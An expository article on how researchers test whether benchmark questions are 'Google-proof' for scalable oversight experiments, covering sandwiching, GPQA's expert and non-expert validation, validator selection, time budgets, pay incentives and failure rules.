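# Testing whether questions are "Google-proof": non-expert validators, web access and time budgets

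## What "Google-proof" means and why oversight research needs it

In AI research, a question is "Google-proof" if skilled people from outside its field fail to answer it even with unrestricted use of the web. The name comes from GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, which tests AI models on biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote its questions to be Google-proof, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026).

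Much of the demand for such questions comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Testing an oversight method requires questions with two features that are hard to combine. Someone must be able to say with authority which answer is right, so that the experiment can be scored, but the people acting as supervisors must be unable to work out or look up the answer themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't need the method.

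### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to run such tests on existing models. The researcher "sandwiches" a model between people who are worse than it at some task and people who are better, then looks for a way to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a coding model, and people who cannot code then try to bring a model to the same standard. In another, the experts are fluent in English and French, while the weaker group knows only one of the languages and has at most a dictionary for the other. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a strict version that keeps the experts, and any data from them, out of training.

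Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experiment. Under their rules, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, "including preexisting written materials", and the experts only judge the result at the end. Their trial run was somewhat looser and used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, with and without a chat assistant. They got 57% right on their own and 75% with the assistant, which got at most 66% by itself. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same three roles to software, with users who can neither fully specify what they want nor reliably check what the model builds.

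A searchable question, meaning one whose answer a person can find on the web without expertise in its field, spoils this design. It breaks the rule about written materials, since a good web page on contract law provides an expert's help indirectly. It also makes an oversight method hard to evaluate, because the method can recover at most the expertise gap, which is expert accuracy minus non-expert accuracy on the same questions. With the published estimate of 90% for experts on MMLU, the gap in the Bowman experiment was about 33 points. If a search engine had raised the unassisted participants' accuracy to, say, 85%, only five points would have remained, and a good method would have looked much like a useless one. If participants can also search during the assisted condition, the researcher cannot tell whether a right answer came from careful questioning of the model or from a web page.

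Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by forbidding web search in the unassisted condition. They probably had to, because, as they note, multiple-choice questions of this sort are fairly common online. Their results also suggest that outside knowledge can easily distort such an experiment, even when participants already have it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. That pattern fits a simple strategy in which participants answer when they know and defer to the model when they don't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without any real oversight, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

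Banning the web also makes the supervisor in an experiment artificially weak, since a person who supervises an AI system at work will normally have a browser open. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues therefore let participants research each question online for about 20 minutes, though without generative AI. To make the answers hard to look up, they had experts write new questions on translation into Lojban (a constructed language) and reworded existing material on law and surgery so that pasting the question into a search engine would not find it. Participants also saw an AI answer that was right 75% of the time, and they finished at 73–74%, no better than if they had always agreed with the AI. This could be because the questions were hard to look up or because participants trusted the AI too much, and they did grow more confident in its wrong answers after their research. Separating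 these explanations requires first testing the questions on people who have the web but don't see an AI answer.

### Search resistance and its five conditions

A question is search-resistant if non-expert validators, who are capable people without training in the question's field, fail to answer it with a given set of tools in a given amount of time. A usable claim of search resistance states who the validators were, what tools and how much time they had, and when the test took place. It also gives the failure rule, which is the number of validators who must fail before the researcher keeps the question.

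Suppose an organic chemist writes a four-option question about the main product when an unusual compound reacts at −78 °C and the mixture then warms to room temperature. The solver has to realise that the product formed in the cold changes into another as the mixture warms, and no web page discusses the compound. Three historians with doctorates each spend 30 minutes on the question with a search engine but no AI tools. All three choose the wrong answer, so the chemist labels the question search-resistant.

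If the validators were biochemistry students instead of historians, they might well recognise the pattern from a year of organic chemistry, and the question would no longer count as Google-proof. Differences of this size turn up even among people recruited as a single group. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of their two tasks, and on each task one person working without assistance far outscored the rest (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on a timed reading task). The researchers dropped both people from the results because the questions were not hard enough for those two to make the experiment meaningful. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

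Whether a question counts as Google-proof depends on which tools the validators may use. With a chat assistant, the historians might find the right option within a minute. In a closed-book test (no search or other tool), they would still fail, but they would also fail to give the melting point of some common salt, which anyone can look up. Failure without the web is therefore no evidence that a question resists search. The claims in this field mostly concern a web-only condition, in which validators may use search engines and websites but no language model. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test for AI agents that browse the web, describes a human trial of this kind, in which top-of-class undergraduates had one hour per question and could search the internet but not use an AI assistant.

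The time budget may matter as much as anything. In four hours, one of the historians could read a textbook chapter on reaction temperature and work out the answer. BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions for browsing agents, is a real example. According to *LakeQA* (2026), BrowseComp's question writers added conditions to any question that another person could answer within ten minutes. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) later used BrowseComp questions to screen annotators. Each candidate tried ten of them with web search alone, had to spend at least two hours before giving up, and had to solve at least two. Enough people passed to staff the project, so people given at least two hours could answer some of the questions that had passed the ten-minute check.

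The date of a test matters because the web keeps growing. If a lecturer posts a worked solution for the chemist's compound in June, three new historians may find it in five minutes, and the March result would no longer hold.

The remaining choice is how many validators must fail. Suppose one of the original three historians had guessed the right option, as a blind guess among four does one time in four. A researcher who discards any question that someone answers correctly would drop this one, but a researcher who requires at least two failures in three would keep it. LiveBrowseComp uses the stricter rule and discards a question if any of three people solves it within 30 minutes.

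### Hard for models, hard to look up, hard for experts

People often run search resistance together with two other properties, and a question can have any one of the three without the rest.

Some questions are hard only for models. In one from an American school test, a student finds that a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the test-taker must choose whether this is because the smooth road has less gravity, more gravity, less friction or more friction. A child can answer it, but two simple question-answering programs published in 2016 got it wrong. This kind of difficulty depends on the program and tends not to last.

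BrowseComp questions are hard to look up but require no expertise. Their writers started from a known fact, added conditions until only that fact fitted, and checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal it. Finding the answer takes patience, but confirming it is easy. The questions were also hard for models when the set was new, because the writers checked that leading models failed on them, but this has changed. LiveBrowseComp tested several models without any search tools, giving each four attempts per question. The best of them, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. Such questions are a fair test of browsing but a poor fit for sandwiching, because no profession is better at them than any other, so the expertise gap would be close to zero.

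A question can be hard for experts but easy to answer by searching. A seismologist will not know the exact magnitude of a minor tremor on a given morning three years ago, but anyone with a browser, or a model with a search tool, can find it in a public earthquake catalogue. Questions that experts cannot settle by any means may resist search, but they have no answer key.

Oversight research needs questions that experts answer reliably and that non-experts get wrong even with web access. The model's accuracy should fall between theirs, high enough that the model is worth consulting and low enough that its answers need checking. Recchia and colleagues set this accuracy directly by choosing questions on which their model was right three times in four.

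### Two earlier filters

Before GPQA, researchers had already tried to screen out questions that yield to shallow searching. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 school science questions for the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, and ran two simple programs on them. One joined the question to each answer option in turn, sent the result as a query to a search engine over a large collection of web text, and picked the option with the best-matching sentence. The other measured how strongly words in the question go together with words in each option, using pointwise mutual information:

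PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that two phrases occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the phrases were independent. The program chose the option with the highest average score. Clark and colleagues put the 2,590 questions that both programs answered incorrectly into a Challenge Set. The set includes a question about which property of a mineral can be judged just by looking (its lustre), but not one about what a barometer measures, because the web text contained sentences stating that answer.

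The filter selected questions that were hard for those programs to answer from that body of text. When Clark and colleagues gave the search program a different collection of sentences, its score on the Challenge Set rose from about 1% to 20%. The near-zero score had been an effect of the selection, but the new text had not made the program competent, since 20% is still slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Human searchers made a larger difference. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) let people write their own queries and mark the useful sentences in the results. On 47 questions, a reading program got 7 right using sentences found by the automatic query and 27 right using sentences that people had picked out. Much of the supporting text was already in the collection, and rewording the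 query was often enough to find it.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used human readers to identify hard questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Five readers saw each question first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to choose an option. Other readers had no time limit. *QuALITY* classed a question as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and 3,360 of the 6,737 questions met that test. A fresh panel without a time limit, deciding by majority vote, still answered 89% of the hard questions correctly, which showed that the questions had sound answers.

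This is already the logic of a Google-proof test, with one group that should succeed and another that should fail. Here, though, the second group was limited by time rather than by a lack of training. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested much the same shortcut for sandwiching, which was to give people who could do the task too little time. Bowman and colleagues adopted it for their reading task, with a five-minute limit per question. The shortcut is easy to use because any careful reader can play the expert, but researchers can learn little from it about supervisors who have plenty of time and still lack the knowledge. Two members of the QuALITY team, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and Samuel Bowman, later worked on GPQA, where the non-experts had the open web and far more than 45 seconds.

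## How GPQA tested its questions on skilled non-experts

David Rein, Samuel Bowman and six colleagues released GPQA in 2023. Rein names scalable oversight as a major motivation in an edited interview transcript, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. For each question, two experts other than the writer checked whether it could be answered, and three non-experts checked whether it was hard to answer by searching the web.

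### From draft to tested question

An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote each question, with four options and an explanation of the correct one. A second expert in the same field answered it and commented on it, and the writer revised it in response. Another expert answered the revised version. Three people with expertise in other sciences then tried to answer it, using any website but no language model. *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical essay in From the New World, describes these three as PhD candidates from other domains.

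One physics question kept its faulty wording even though an expert noticed the problem. It asked about the Kraus operators of a quantum state that noise has altered. Kraus operators are matrices that describe how a process changes a state. The first expert admitted to a careless mistake and pointed out that two basic conditions would have eliminated the wrong options. This expert liked the question and did not object to its wording. The second expert did object, because Kraus operators belong to the process and not to the state. Writers revised their questions only once, after the first expert's comments, so this objection came too late to change the wording.

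A physicist who contacted the team after the release said the intended answer was still recognisable. Experts can often work out the intended meaning despite such an error. But a non-expert who reads online that Kraus operators describe processes, and then meets a question about the operators "of a state", can't easily tell whether the question is wrong or they have misunderstood the page. Bad wording may therefore make a question harder to answer by searching without making it a better test of expertise.

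### Time and pay

The non-experts spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question, which the GPQA paper's abstract rounds down to "over 30 minutes". This is an average, not a minimum or a limit. Some attempts must have been shorter, and a question could have passed the test partly because someone gave up early.

A rough breakdown of the project's costs assumes 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each expert and 20 minutes for each non-expert, or two hours of paid time in total. The non-experts spent 35 minutes instead of 20, partly out of interest and partly because they could earn large bonuses for correct answers. The bonuses matter because a validator paid a flat fee could pick an option at random, and in the data a wrong guess would look the same as a wrong answer given after real effort.

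*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts GPQA's pay at about $95 an hour. The dataset cost around $120,000, not counting the lead researcher's salary. For comparison, Pang and colleagues paid the untimed readers who checked QuALITY an average of $15.96 an hour. That included a 50-cent bonus each time a reader matched the majority on both the answer and whether the question was answerable.

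Jin and colleagues use "lazy consensus" to describe the tendency of reviewers on a fixed fee to approve doubtful questions because they lose nothing by doing so. They think GPQA's bonuses reduce this risk but do not formally rule it out. The risk seems to have been small while GPQA's experts were choosing an answer, since a lazy expert would mostly get questions wrong. It was greater afterwards, when an expert who had chosen a different answer from the writer's had to decide whether to defend it or concede. Some of GPQA's figures depend on those concessions.

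### What the accuracy figures measure

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 65% | How often experts chose the writer's answer |
| 74% | The same, after also counting cases where the expert later recognised a mistake |
| 34% | How often non-experts with the web chose the writer's answer |
| 25% | Expected score from guessing among four options |

GPQA's main set has 448 questions, but the 65% comes from everything the team collected, before any filtering. It can be read in two ways. When an expert disagrees with the writer, the question may be flawed, or the expert may simply have got a hard question wrong. To separate the two, the team read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had acknowledged or described an error of their own. Adding these cases back gives the higher figure:

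65% + (0.25 × 35%) ≈ 74%

By this count, up to 26% of the questions collected could be flawed. The true share is probably lower, because experts don't always notice or mention their mistakes. A later chemistry test suggests that the accuracy of individual experts can greatly understate the quality of an answer key. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged only 73.3%, yet at least five of the eight chose the labelled answer on 94% of them. When two or three chemists got a question wrong, they usually picked different wrong options, as one would expect if their knowledge had different gaps. One chemist scored 94.1% within his own speciality.

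GPQA's 65% expert accuracy is thus compatible with a mostly correct answer key. It can't confirm that the key is mostly correct, because each question had only two expert validators, so there is no majority to settle the answer when they disagree.

The 74% is useful for judging the questions but not for calculating the expertise gap, because it gives experts credit for answers they got wrong at the time and makes no such allowance for non-experts. The like-for-like comparison is 65% for experts against 34% for non-experts, a gap of 31 points. Bowman and colleagues found a similar gap of 33 points in their MMLU experiment, where non-experts had no web access. The gap in GPQA was about as large even though non-experts could search the web and spent over 35 minutes per question on average.

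Non-experts scored 34%, above the 25% expected from guessing, although guesses account for much of that score. A wrong answer also doesn't always show that a question resists search. If the question writer's answer is wrong, a non-expert who finds the right one online is marked as having failed, and this happens more reliably the better the non-expert is at searching. Questions with wrong answer keys can therefore look extremely Google-proof, which is one reason the expert checks matter even if search resistance is the only concern.

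### The Diamond subset

Most users of GPQA now run only its Diamond subset of 198 questions. For a question to qualify, at least two of its three non-experts had to get it wrong. Both experts also had to get it right, though one was enough if the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Short descriptions usually leave out this exception.

GPQA's headline accuracies of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts do not apply to the Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, lists both figures beside the Diamond scores, but 34% cannot be the non-expert accuracy there. If at most one of three non-experts answered each question correctly, their combined accuracy is at most 33.3%. Low non-expert accuracy on Diamond is therefore partly a result of how the team selected the questions.

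Requiring two experts to agree makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a bad question gets into the Diamond set. If a question had no defensible answer and both experts guessed independently, they would both pick the writer's option one time in sixteen. An expert can also reach the right option through faulty reasoning. Allowing for such cases, GPQA estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. Its guess that the share is near the top of that range is not supported by any measurement.

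A later check favours their guess. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 new experts, 17 of whom had a doctorate in a relevant field, go through all 198 questions. The researchers marked seven questions (about 3.5%) as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the original writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already expressed doubt about the answer, but the question was kept.

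The 3.5% may be somewhat low because the new experts saw a solution that a language model had drafted from the writer's own explanation, which they then accepted, revised or rewrote. People are more likely to agree with an answer when they read a plausible argument for it than when they have to work it out themselves. Even so, GPQA compares well with Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test whose reviewers spent at most about five minutes checking each item. Jin and colleagues cite an audit which found that about 29% of that test's biology and chemistry items conflicted with the published literature. The two checks used different methods, so the ratio between the two figures means little, but a difference this large probably reflects the extra time GPQA's experts spent.

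### What the test covers

For each question in GPQA's Diamond set, at least two of three people with advanced training in another science chose a wrong answer in 2023, despite having web access, a financial incentive to succeed and, on average, more than half an hour. This is much stronger evidence that a question is hard to look up than its writer's opinion. But because only three people tried each question, the results are more informative about the set as a whole than about any particular question.

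The test does not show why the non-experts failed. From the New World argues that a Google-proof question requires better information retrieval than search engines offer, and that GPQA is wrongly described as a test of reasoning. The human results can't show whether missing knowledge or weak reasoning caused the failures, because non-experts lack both the facts of a field and practice in reasoning with them. Either kind of failure is enough for an oversight experiment at first, but if non-experts failed because a fact was hard to find, one new web page could make the question searchable. A question that takes several steps of trained judgement should stay difficult for longer.

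GPQA's non-experts were scientists who could read technical papers and handle unfamiliar notation, so their failure is good evidence that most of the public would fail too. It is weaker evidence about people closer to the subject, such as undergraduates in the field, and about professional searchers, such as patent examiners and medical librarians. The non-experts also differed in how close their own field was to the question's. A chemist has a considerable advantage over a physicist on a molecular biology question, and the overall 34% accuracy averages over these differences.

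There is also a gap in the evidence on longer time budgets. The dataset records how long the questions take experts, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), a study of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, used the mean of two expert time annotations for each Diamond question as its measure of human time. But a non-expert would also need time to learn the relevant part of the field, and there's no obvious way to convert expert times into non-expert times.

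The procedure also didn't measure the effect of AI assistance, because it excluded language models by design. This was a small omission when GPQA came out, since GPT-4 scored 39% and a non-expert who copied its answers would have gained only about five points. The omission is no longer small, because Artificial Analysis now lists a top score of 96.3% on Diamond, by GPT-6 Astra.

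## Choosing validators and setting their time and pay

A researcher repeating GPQA's test on a new question set has to decide who will try the questions, how long they will work and how to pay them. If the validators are too strong or too patient, the researcher will lose some good questions. It is worse if they search badly, stop early or have no reason to try, because they will fail on questions that are easy to look up and the researcher will wrongly call those questions Google-proof.

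### Skill

A non-expert can fail because they never find the relevant page, or because they find it but can't understand it. The right kind of validator depends on which of these makes the questions hard.

One German question in *HyperBrowseComp* is about a YouTuber who drives through a city in a truck-driving game to show off its updated map. The solver has to find the video and the moment when the YouTuber comments on a speed-limit sign and a badly modelled pavement. They then have to find the real street, notice a bank a few metres back, and open that bank's 2010 remuneration report to see which part of the business had the second-highest operating profit. This takes patience, good German and a sense of what sources exist. A doctorate in chemistry doesn't help, so someone who searches for a living would probably do better than most professors.

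The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is close to the opposite extreme. A typical question describes a laboratory experiment, often with a picture of the result, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists learn much of what they need for such problems in lab meetings and hallway conversations, not from textbooks. A good searcher might find the right protocol within minutes but miss the fault in the picture, which a scientist from a neighbouring field might recognise.

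Scientists from other fields are usually the stronger test for technical questions, and trained searchers are for questions that depend on finding an obscure page. A mixed panel would be better than either if the researcher can afford it, because a single group's failure to answer a question may only reflect that group's particular weakness.

Complete novices are a weaker test than both. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had only the internet with novices who had language models, on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Novices suited that study because it measured how much AI helps people without training, but they are less suitable for judging whether a question is Google-proof. A novice who opens a virology paper may not know which of its terms to search for next, so their failure is weak evidence of how a physics graduate would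 do. More time makes up for some of this, and Zhang's participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, enough to learn a fair amount.

Validators should be at least as capable as the people who will later act as supervisors in an oversight experiment. If a researcher tests questions on novices and then recruits graduate students as supervisors, the questions will be easier for the supervisors than they were for the novices.

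#### How the Virology Capabilities Test used non-experts

Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions to the VCT. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts also tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. After these steps, 322 questions remained.

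SecureBio did not separate the questions that failed expert review from those that non-experts solved, so we can't tell how many of the other 180 or so were searchable. Its announcement also omits the number of non-experts per question and their time budget. The testing may have been as careful as GPQA's, but without those two figures the claim is hard to compare with anyone else's.

Images may account for some of the difficulty. Of the 322 questions, 221 include one, and a picture of a failed experiment is harder to enter into a search engine than a sentence is. Some questions may have survived for this reason rather than because they need a virologist's judgement. The set also seems to have changed since the announcement, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full test as 279 questions, 172 of which need images.

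A larger problem for oversight research is that the experts also did badly. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their own expertise, so the expertise gap would have been only about 22 points even if non-experts had scored zero. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer reflects a consensus among a few virologists, which an individual virologist often fails to reproduce. That may well be right, but when most virologists miss a question, a non-expert's failure is poor evidence that the question separates virologists from everyone else. The remedy is to have experts answer the questions with the same tools as the non-experts. Zhang had expert scores of this kind, obtained with only the internet, for four of the eight task sets.

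#### Checking that validators can search

A validator who never finds anything will fail both an obscure question and one whose answer is on the second page of search results, so their failures give no information about the questions. A researcher needs evidence that a validator sometimes succeeds before counting that validator's failures.

The *LiveBrowseComp* team did not rely on qualifications for this, although its annotators all had undergraduate degrees, strong English and experience of similar work. Candidates also had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. If a candidate has the same chance p of solving each question, and the ten attempts are independent, the probability of passing is

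1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

Requiring candidates to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions is a fairly lenient bar that still removes most people who can't do the work. People solve roughly 30% of BrowseComp questions when they have a couple of hours for each, and a candidate at that level would pass about 85% of the time. A candidate who solves 10% would pass about 26% of the time. Raising the bar to three in ten would cut the weaker candidate's chance to 7%, but it would also turn away 38% of candidates at the 30% level.

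Screening candidates this way is expensive, however. Because of the two-hour minimum, someone who solved two questions and gave up on eight would have spent at least 16 hours on the eight failures. At the project's hourly rate of about $9.60, that is more than $150 of work per candidate before they have tested any new questions.

An exam built from existing datasets may measure the wrong skill. The top-of-class students who tried *HyperBrowseComp*'s questions had scored over 90% on such an exam, which drew on datasets for question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). Their scores are good evidence that they read carefully, but much weaker evidence that they can find an obscure video or a scanned report.

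Researchers who copy the ten-question test should probably no longer use BrowseComp for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *EvoBrowseComp* that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data, so a candidate might now pass by finding the leaked answers. For technical question sets, researchers can better screen candidates with rejected questions that earlier validators answered by searching. These questions are in the right field, are known to be searchable, and have already been paid for.

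### Time

*LiveBrowseComp* is a good test of how much the time budget matters because people tried its questions under two time rules. Each question first had to pass the 30-minute screen by three people. A separate group later tried questions from the finished set and solved 31% of them, with each person required to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

For every question in the finished set, three people had tried for half an hour and failed, yet almost a third of the longer attempts succeeded. The team could accurately call the questions search-resistant at 30 minutes but not at two hours. If several people had spent two hours on each question, the share of questions solved by at least one person would presumably have been higher.

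The extra time very likely accounts for most of the difference, but it may not explain all of it. The two groups consisted of different people, and some questions probably passed the first test by luck, since three people can all miss something that a fourth would find.

The second group also tried questions from BrowseComp and solved 30%. This is close to the result of BrowseComp's own human trial. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, experienced trainers attempted 1,255 questions and solved 29.2% within two hours. That figure includes answers that didn't match the reference answer. Only 86.4% matched, so the trainers gave the expected answer to about 25% of the questions they tried. For the roughly 50 answers that didn't match, either the trainer or the answer key could have been wrong.

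The 30% and 31% figures show that *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions were no harder over two hours than BrowseComp's, although its screen lasted 30 minutes and BrowseComp's only ten. This is partly by design, since *LiveBrowseComp*'s writers had practised on BrowseComp questions to match their difficulty. It may also be that few people solve such questions between the tenth and the thirtieth minute, so the longer limit removes few additional questions. A researcher who wants questions that remain unsolved after two hours probably has to test them for that long.

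#### Minimum, maximum and average times

"Two hours per question" can mean that validators had to keep trying for two hours, that they had to stop after two hours, or that two hours was the average. The trials below used different time rules. *VeriWeb* (2025) contains 302 long web research tasks, most of which require several connected searches.

| Trial | Time rule | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| *LiveBrowseComp*, follow-up group | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% |
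| BrowseComp questions, same group | At least 2 hours before giving up | 30% |
| EvoBrowseComp (Wang and colleagues) | At most 2 hours | 22% |
| *HyperBrowseComp*, sample of 30 | Could give up after 1 hour | 50% |
| *VeriWeb*, sample of 50 | At most 12 minutes | 0% |

These percentages help show how each kind of rule affects a result. They can't be used to rank the sets by difficulty, because both the questions and the people differed.

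A short time limit can make tasks look impossible. For the 12-minute trial, *VeriWeb* drew ten tasks from each of five difficulty levels, defined by how well AI agents performed. Five people with at least a bachelor's degree tried the tasks but completed none. They produced 47% of the required items on the easiest level and 40%, 15%, 6% and 1% on the successively harder levels.

Yet people with similar qualifications had written the answer key. They worked in sessions of one to two hours, with the task already broken into steps and reviewers checking the results. After finding the answers, they each recorded a demonstration of the search, and these demonstrations average 272.5 actions such as clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Doing that many in 12 minutes would take one action every 2.6 seconds, with no time to read anything. The team chose 12 minutes because several kinds of AI agent take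 about that long, which is reasonable for comparing people with agents at equal speed. But a test of search resistance with the same limit would have passed all 50 tasks because people had too little time.

Researchers can check whether the time budget is too short by asking validators for partial findings, even when the final answer is a single word. If validators have found 40% of an answer when time runs out, they are making progress and probably need more time.

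Another problem with long time limits is fatigue. Wang and colleagues asked six people to try 100 questions each, with a browser but no AI assistant. They gave up on 78% of the questions after the full two hours, which amounts to about 156 hours of unsuccessful searching per person, or nearly four working weeks. Their later attempts may have been less energetic. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a 2024 study of how well people can judge AI-written solutions to maths problems, capped each person's total work at four hours to prevent fatigue and learning effects.

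Faulty questions may also have contributed to the 78%. AI agents wrote the EvoBrowseComp questions, and when people checked 400 of them against the supporting evidence, about 12% failed at least one check. More time won't help a validator find the expected answer if the question contradicts its evidence.

A minimum time stops validators from quitting early, but it only affects those who give up. In *HyperBrowseComp*'s trial, solvers answered 15 of the 30 questions correctly, gave up on only four, and submitted wrong answers to the other 11. A minimum time would not have kept them searching on those 11, because they already had an answer they were willing to submit. When questions have short open answers, researchers could tell validators that an answer is wrong and let them continue until the time is up. This would not work for multiple-choice questions with four options, because validators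 could eliminate the options one by one.

The hour in that trial was also the minimum before solvers could give up, not a cut-off, and many carried on past it. The median attempt lasted 54.6 minutes and the mean was 89.5 minutes. For the ten Thai questions, the median was about an hour and the mean was 159.7 minutes, so the five slowest attempts must have averaged more than four hours. These are elapsed times and may include breaks. Summarising the trial as "one hour per question" would make the questions look easier to solve in an hour than they were, and quoting the mean would greatly overstate how long a typical solver worked.

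The average time validators spend on a question is weak evidence that it resists search. Suppose two validators give up after five minutes and a third works for 95. The average is 35 minutes, the same as GPQA's, but only one person has tested the question properly. Averages are more useful for tasks that people complete. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of 753 search and coding tasks by the average time three experts needed to solve them, up to an hour, and the experts' times agreed well (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If nobody solves a question, the average shows only how long people worked before they stopped.

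For a question set meant for oversight research, I expect the most useful rule would be to require validators to spend a minimum time on a question before giving up, and to report the median and shortest times among the failed attempts.

That minimum should be based on the time allowed in the planned experiment. Recchia and colleagues gave their participants about 20 minutes per question, so a 30-minute test would leave some margin for a similar study but would be too short for one in which supervisors have an afternoon.

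### Pay

*LiveBrowseComp*'s annotators worked for a third-party company that paid them about $9.60 an hour, and the team reports no bonus for solving a question. On these terms, a validator earns the same for finding the answer, giving up, or leaving a search page open while doing something else. Giving up is often the most attractive choice because a hard search is tedious and the next question might be more enjoyable. Nobody can easily tell whether a validator who gave up could have found the answer, and the researcher counts the failure as evidence that the question is hard to answer by searching.

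A two-hour minimum helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the validator spends the time searching. A flat fee without a minimum is worse than an hourly wage, because it rewards speed. In the 12-minute trial, *VeriWeb* paid $20 per attempt, which works out to $100 an hour for someone who used the full time and would have been $300 an hour for someone who stopped after four minutes.

In most studies, researchers can spot people who aren't trying from their scores. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) paid its judges for completing the work and didn't tell them whether they had judged correctly. It excluded four judges whose judgements were statistically no better than chance. This check doesn't work in a test of search resistance, because on good questions hard-working validators will also score close to chance.

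Researchers can restore the check by mixing in questions that earlier validators solved by searching. A validator who fails most of these is either not trying or unable to search, so their other failures should not count. Researchers can also collect search records, as *LiveBrowseComp* did by having annotators list every page they visited and note their total time. A list of three pages after 30 minutes is a clear warning of a poor search, though a long list doesn't prove that someone searched well.

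#### How large a bonus needs to be

A bonus for correct answers gives validators a reason to keep going. Suppose a validator has searched for 15 minutes and is deciding whether to continue for another 30. Let Δp be the increase in their chance of answering correctly, B the bonus, and c what the extra half hour costs them in effort and lost earnings. If they care only about money and effort, they will continue when

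Δp × B > c

Suppose a question has four options and the validator has a decent chance of finding a page with the answer. Another half hour of searching might raise their chance of being right from 25%, the chance with a blind guess, to 65%. A $50 bonus for a correct answer then makes the half hour worth $20 on average. If the answer is very hard to look up, the half hour might raise their chance only to 30%, and the same bonus makes it worth $2.50.

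The bonus is therefore weakest on the questions that are hardest to look up, but validators who quit those questions early would probably have failed anyway. It has the most effect on questions that look hard but can be answered by searching, which are the ones the researcher most needs validators to solve.

The basic pay determines how large the bonus has to be. At $20 per 12-minute task, a validator who searches for an extra half hour gives up two and a half other tasks, worth $50. Even on the searchable question above, the bonus would have to exceed $125 to make up for this. A validator on an hourly wage is paid for the extra half hour, so the bonus only has to outweigh the tedium. An hourly wage plus a moderate bonus should therefore be cheaper than a flat fee plus a bonus large enough to have the same effect.

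A validator's effort depends on their own estimate of Δp, which may be too low. After ten failures in a row, a validator may reasonably conclude that they can't earn the bonus and stop trying on the eleventh question, even if its answer can be found by searching. Including some questions that people can solve also helps here, since it keeps the bonus attainable. A bonus for correct answers also gives validators a reason to consult a chatbot in secret.

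Researchers could also pay for good work that does not end in a correct answer. *VeriWeb* set aside a $20 bonus for each review of its demonstrations and split it between two competing teams of reviewers, giving $16 to the team with the more thorough and useful feedback and $4 to the other. A similar prize for the validator who gets furthest on a question that nobody solves would reward persistence that a bonus for correct answers would not. Someone would have to read and compare the search records, though, which would be slower and more subjective than checking an answer.

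There is little direct evidence on how much these choices change the results. The closest comparison is on BrowseComp, where *LiveBrowseComp*'s annotators solved 30% of the questions for a modest wage and OpenAI's trainers solved 29.2%. If the wage had made the annotators careless, they would probably have done noticeably worse than the trainers, unless the trainers were careless too. The two-hour minimum may have partly substituted for a bonus, since a person who has to stay with a question for two hours has little reason not to try to solve it.

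## What counts as failure, and how often the rule errs

After a validator tries a question, the researcher scores the attempt as a success or a failure, then applies the failure rule to three such scores to decide whether to keep or drop the question. Both steps can introduce errors, and the size of some of them can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Scoring the attempts

| What happened | How to score it |
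|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Failure, after a check of the answer key and the grading |
| Gave up after the minimum time | Failure |
| Gave up before the minimum time | No result; someone else tries the question |
| Ran out of time | Failure for that time budget only |
| Right answer by guessing | Failure |
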